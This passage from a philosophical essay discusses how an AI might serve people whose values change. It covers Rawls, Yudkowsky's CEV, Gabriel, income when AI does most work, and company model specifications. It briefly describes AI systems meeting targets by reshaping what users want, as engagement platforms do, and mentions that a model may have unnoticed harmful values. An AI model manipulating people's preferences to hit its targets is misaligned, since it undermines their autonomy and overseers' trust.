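Even a perfect record of someone's values goes out of date. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe how people's preferences change through learning, reflection, adaptation to circumstances, drift and deliberate effort, as when someone practises an art to appreciate it better. An AI can allow for learning by asking what a person would prefer if she were better informed. This doesn't help when someone takes up a new way of life, because she may be no better informed than before. If the AI serves her present preferences, it could favour ones she is about to give up. If it averages her preferences over time, it has to decide how much weight to give her views at 20 relative to her views at 70.

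Under Rawls's principle of postponement, people should, other things equal, keep their options open until the facts are clear. An AI facing this kind of uncertainty could follow a similar principle on a person's behalf by giving her things that would be useful under many different plans.

Suppose that help tailored to a person's ends is worth 10 to her if it fits them and 2 if it doesn't, while the same effort spent on common means is worth 7 either way. If *p* is the chance that the tailored help fits, tailored help is better on average when 10*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 7, that is, when *p* is above 62.5 per cent. Suppose also that the AI has an 80 per cent chance of reading her ends correctly today, and that there is a 30 per cent chance they will later change.

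| | Chance that tailored help fits | Average value of tailored help | Value of common means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI can adjust the help later | 80% | 8.4 | 7 |
| The AI cannot adjust the help later | 80% × 70% = 56% | 6.5 | 7 |

These numbers are invented, and the second row assumes that the help fits only if the AI read her correctly and her ends stayed the same. But the example shows why it matters whether the AI's influence lasts. With the same understanding of her, the AI should help with her ends if it can correct itself and provide common means if it can't.

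An AI may also change the ends it is supposed to serve. Edelman and colleagues describe how a person's desire for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for a social media platform, then a count of daily users for the company and revenue for its investors. The platform can improve all these figures by making her scroll more, and she may gradually come to want what it offers. An AI with a target for satisfied ends can similarly meet it by making her easier to satisfy, but it can't raise her income or secure her right to vote by changing what she wants. This is a strong argument for providing means, though an AI that does so can still influence her through the options it makes easiest to use.

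Rawls's principle applies only when other things are equal, and they aren't when postponing a decision would destroy one of the options. If the grandmother in Porto is 84, Ruth can't wait ten years to find out whether she still wants to talk to her. An AI that kept everyone's options open forever would also frustrate people who want to commit themselves, such as the novice who is ready to take her vows. The principle gives an AI reason to put off its own irreversible choices, but no reason to delay Ruth's.

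An AI that provided only means would give Ruth both a translation service and Portuguese lessons. In March it would translate because she asked, without mentioning her plan from January. She could not accuse it of interfering, but a friend who knew about the plan would probably have mentioned it.

### Rights and income when AI does most of the work

The case for promoting common means depends on rights and money remaining useful. Edelman and colleagues warn that profitable companies may soon be staffed mainly by AI, and that states which no longer need people as taxpayers or soldiers will face less pressure to invest in their welfare. They compare such states to those that rely on oil revenue, which have often neglected their citizens despite great wealth.

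Someone who lives on a grant cannot threaten to stop working, as a worker can. An income of 100 units that the owners of an AI could cancel next year may therefore be worth less than one of 80 units that nobody could cancel. Rawls's index can partly allow for this, because it covers what people can expect over their whole lives. Anyone using it in such an economy would have to consider who controls the payments as well as their size.

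Price changes would also affect what an income can buy. Suppose Petra and Samir each have an income of 100 units. Petra spends 80 on goods that AI systems can make and 20 on music lessons from a human teacher, and Samir spends 20 on such goods and 80 on lessons. If the goods fall to a tenth of their price and the lessons become three times as expensive, Petra can buy everything she bought before for 8 + 60 = 68 units, while Samir would need 2 + 240 = 242. Their incomes are still equal, but only Petra's covers what she used to buy. Nagel's objection that primary goods favour some conceptions of the good would then apply, because the same income would be less useful to people who mainly want one another's time.

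Some rights would remain more useful than others. Freedom of religion protects a believer whether or not anyone needs her work, but a right to strike is of little use to someone whom nobody employs. The vote might become more valuable, since it could be the main influence that ordinary people still had over those who ran the AI systems. Ordinary people would then have even more reason to care about what Rawls called the fair value of the political liberties.

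Self-respect is harder to predict. Rawls wanted society to act as employer of last resort, but people may not feel that their efforts matter if the state invents jobs for them that machines could do better. An amateur choir may be a better model, since its members value one another's singing even though they know professionals sing better. If people have enough time, company and places to meet, the social bases of self-respect could survive the loss of much paid work.

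Access to AI might itself belong on the list, since people can use it for so many purposes. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues for wide access to AI to help more people solve problems and create opportunities, and says that neither its benefits nor its control should be concentrated in a few hands. Sharing control is more demanding than widening access, since someone may have excellent access to an AI system on terms that its owner can change overnight. Rawls left a share in the control of industry off his list of basic liberties, a decision that looks harder to defend if most people have no wages and a few companies own the systems that produce nearly everything.

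Edelman and colleagues would go beyond means by changing what companies get paid for. They describe AI "market intermediaries" that bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay suppliers according to how much the customers' lives improve by the customers' own standards. A gym, for example, would earn money from its members' lasting vitality instead of their membership fees. This would give companies a reason to care about ends, but also a reason to influence how the intermediary measures a good life. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the problems they have yet to solve.

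### Common conditions, with personal help on request

A division between common means and personal ends would resemble what Yudkowsky thought CEV might produce. He expected humanity's extrapolated volition to choose "a small set of universal background rules" and not optimise every detail of people's lives. He meant rules that work like laws of nature, not regulations. For example, people now live under the rule that they grow old, weaken and die, and he hoped for the opposite. The new rules should be few enough for anyone to learn, and people should be able to understand and predict how they work. The AI should leave options open and wait where humanity had not yet decided which way to go.

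This was only his guess about the result, and he kept it out of the initial dynamic. He thought such rules would make the program more complicated, introduce errors, and be irrelevant if humanity didn't want to live inside its own extrapolated volition. He also expected them to be harder to remove later than to add.

Someone who defends the division would take it as a premise instead of predicting that extrapolation would lead to it. This would matter if extrapolation gave a surprising answer. Suppose most people's extrapolated wishes favoured an AI that managed everyone's daily life to make it as holy, or as cheerful, as possible. CEV might then manage people's lives this way, whereas an AI built around the division would not, unless each person asked.

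Yudkowsky's point about what is hard to remove also counts against an AI that starts by managing lives, because it would shape the people who might later object, and they could lose the wish to run their own affairs. People who begin with common conditions and personal control can widen the AI's role later if they like the results. So the division seems the safer place to start, provided that people can amend it. Yudkowsky's view is similar in spirit. He suggested that CEV might give humanity a breathing space to grow up, and his only advice for life afterwards was to take things slowly.

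On Gabriel's minimalist conception of alignment, developers tie AI to some plausible scheme of human values and avoid unsafe outcomes. On the maximalist conception, they align it with the correct or best scheme for a whole society or the world. Gabriel argues that we may eventually have to go beyond the minimalist aim, because a safe and reliable AI could still fall far short of what is best. CEV has a maximalist aim, although Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know what the best scheme contains. The division fits neither conception neatly, because the AI would do little about people's ends but would have the enormous task of securing basic capabilities for everyone on Earth.

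Gabriel also compares possible targets for an AI that serves one person. An AI that follows her instructions literally may give her what she asked for but not what she meant, as happened to King Midas. One that follows her informed preferences may still help her to harm herself or others, because people can be well informed and reason well but still have harmful aims. An AI could instead serve her objective interests, which on Gabriel's account include health, education, relationships and the capabilities that Sen describes. He thinks people disagree less about these than about which ends are rational, and suggests that AI should at least not act against them. But serving her interests isn't enough either, because it might be in her interest to steal. Gabriel prefers principles that combine a person's own direction with constraints, as in John Stuart Mill's view that people may do as they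 wish unless they harm others. The division between common means and personal ends has the same structure, with common constraints and guarantees around the choices each person makes for herself.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar position by considering what makes a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't claim to be certain about what a person values. When she faces a choice between very different lives, it helps her choose with good information and doesn't pretend to know which is best. It also recognises that her values can take priority over her immediate requests, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour many AI systems, each following standards suited to its role, over one system that pursues humanity's combined preferences. This would also make mistakes easier to undo, because people could replace one bad assistant without rebuilding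 the rest.

### What AI companies ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the company's assistant as a tool for empowering users and developers, which users can customise to suit their needs. The company aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. This puts the emphasis on a person's own direction. For Ruth, it suggests an assistant that translates when she asks, and which she can set up as a language teacher if she prefers.

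*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses to train its model Claude, gives more weight to what a person would want on reflection. It asks Claude to consider people's immediate desires, deeper goals, the standards they take for granted, their right to make decisions within their own lives, and their long-term wellbeing. If a programmer wants Claude to fix a bug in a way Claude thinks is mistaken, Claude can raise its concerns but should still fix it her way. If she mentions that her boss will fire her unless the code works, Claude might notice her stress and consider whether to address it.

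Their test for dependence is whether the person "would endorse on reflection" the way she relies on Claude. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it herself, but the answer changes if she has said that she wants to improve her skills. Ruth said that about her Portuguese, so Claude would have a reason to mention that goal. It could, for instance, translate the message and then suggest that she try writing the first sentence of the reply.

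Askell and colleagues tell Claude to care about people's flourishing without being paternalistic or imposing its own idea of what is good for them. They suggest that it draw on humanity's wisdom about how to be a good presence in someone's life, which includes being honest and excludes flattery and moralising. This guidance avoids both simple obedience and an elaborate theory of Ruth's ideal self, but it leaves a great deal to Claude's judgement. They admit that deciding how much latitude to give users is difficult. One user who mentions her earlier plan might welcome a reminder of it, while another would find the reminder irritating from a machine.

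Both companies are writing for products that people can stop using. For a system that people could not easily give up, the most relevant part of Anthropic's document may be the priority it gives to human oversight. For now, Askell and colleagues put not undermining that oversight above Claude's other values, because training is imperfect and a model may have harmful values that nobody has noticed. If this works, people can still correct a model that is too quick to give advice or too slow to offer help.

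### Whose direction counts

Suppose that in January Ruth had also told the assistant, "Don't translate for me, even if I ask," and in March she asks it to translate. An AI that helps only at her direction now has two conflicting instructions from her. If it always obeys the latest one, she can never use it to keep a resolution, but if it always obeys the earlier one, she is stuck with a decision she may have made when she wasn't thinking clearly.

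Extrapolation could break the tie, but Ruth might reasonably prefer a rule that she can understand. In January the assistant could have offered to let her cancel the ban at any time, with the cancellation taking effect only the next morning. This would protect her plan from a decision she makes when tired in the evening, while leaving the final choice to her. They could agree on an exception for urgent messages, such as news that the grandmother is in hospital. A longer delay would make sense if she were asking the AI to give away her savings, because she could not easily get them back. She might also want to protect some things from any instruction, as London and Heidari's thresholds protect basic capabilities.

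People also differ in how readily they ask for help. A confident professional may give her assistant instructions all day, while Bina, who was told growing up that school was not for girls, may never ask about schooling. If personal help comes only on request, people who already expect the most will probably get the most. An AI could reduce this gap by telling everyone what help is available and giving each person an equal claim on its time. This would fit Rawls's division of responsibility, since people would decide for themselves how to use their share. Young children and people with severe dementia would still need someone to speak for them.

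Another kind of loss comes from many people's separate choices, and no individual request can prevent it. If assistants translate well for everyone who asks, far fewer people may learn a second language. Ruth could master Portuguese and find that the grandmother's neighbours now prefer to talk to foreigners through a machine. Each neighbour made a reasonable choice without choosing the overall result, as did the farming households who hired contractors. People who wanted to preserve unassisted conversation would have to argue for it together, perhaps by asking their schools to keep teaching languages. An AI that served them separately could still help by showing them the combined effect of their choices while there were still enough speakers to change it.
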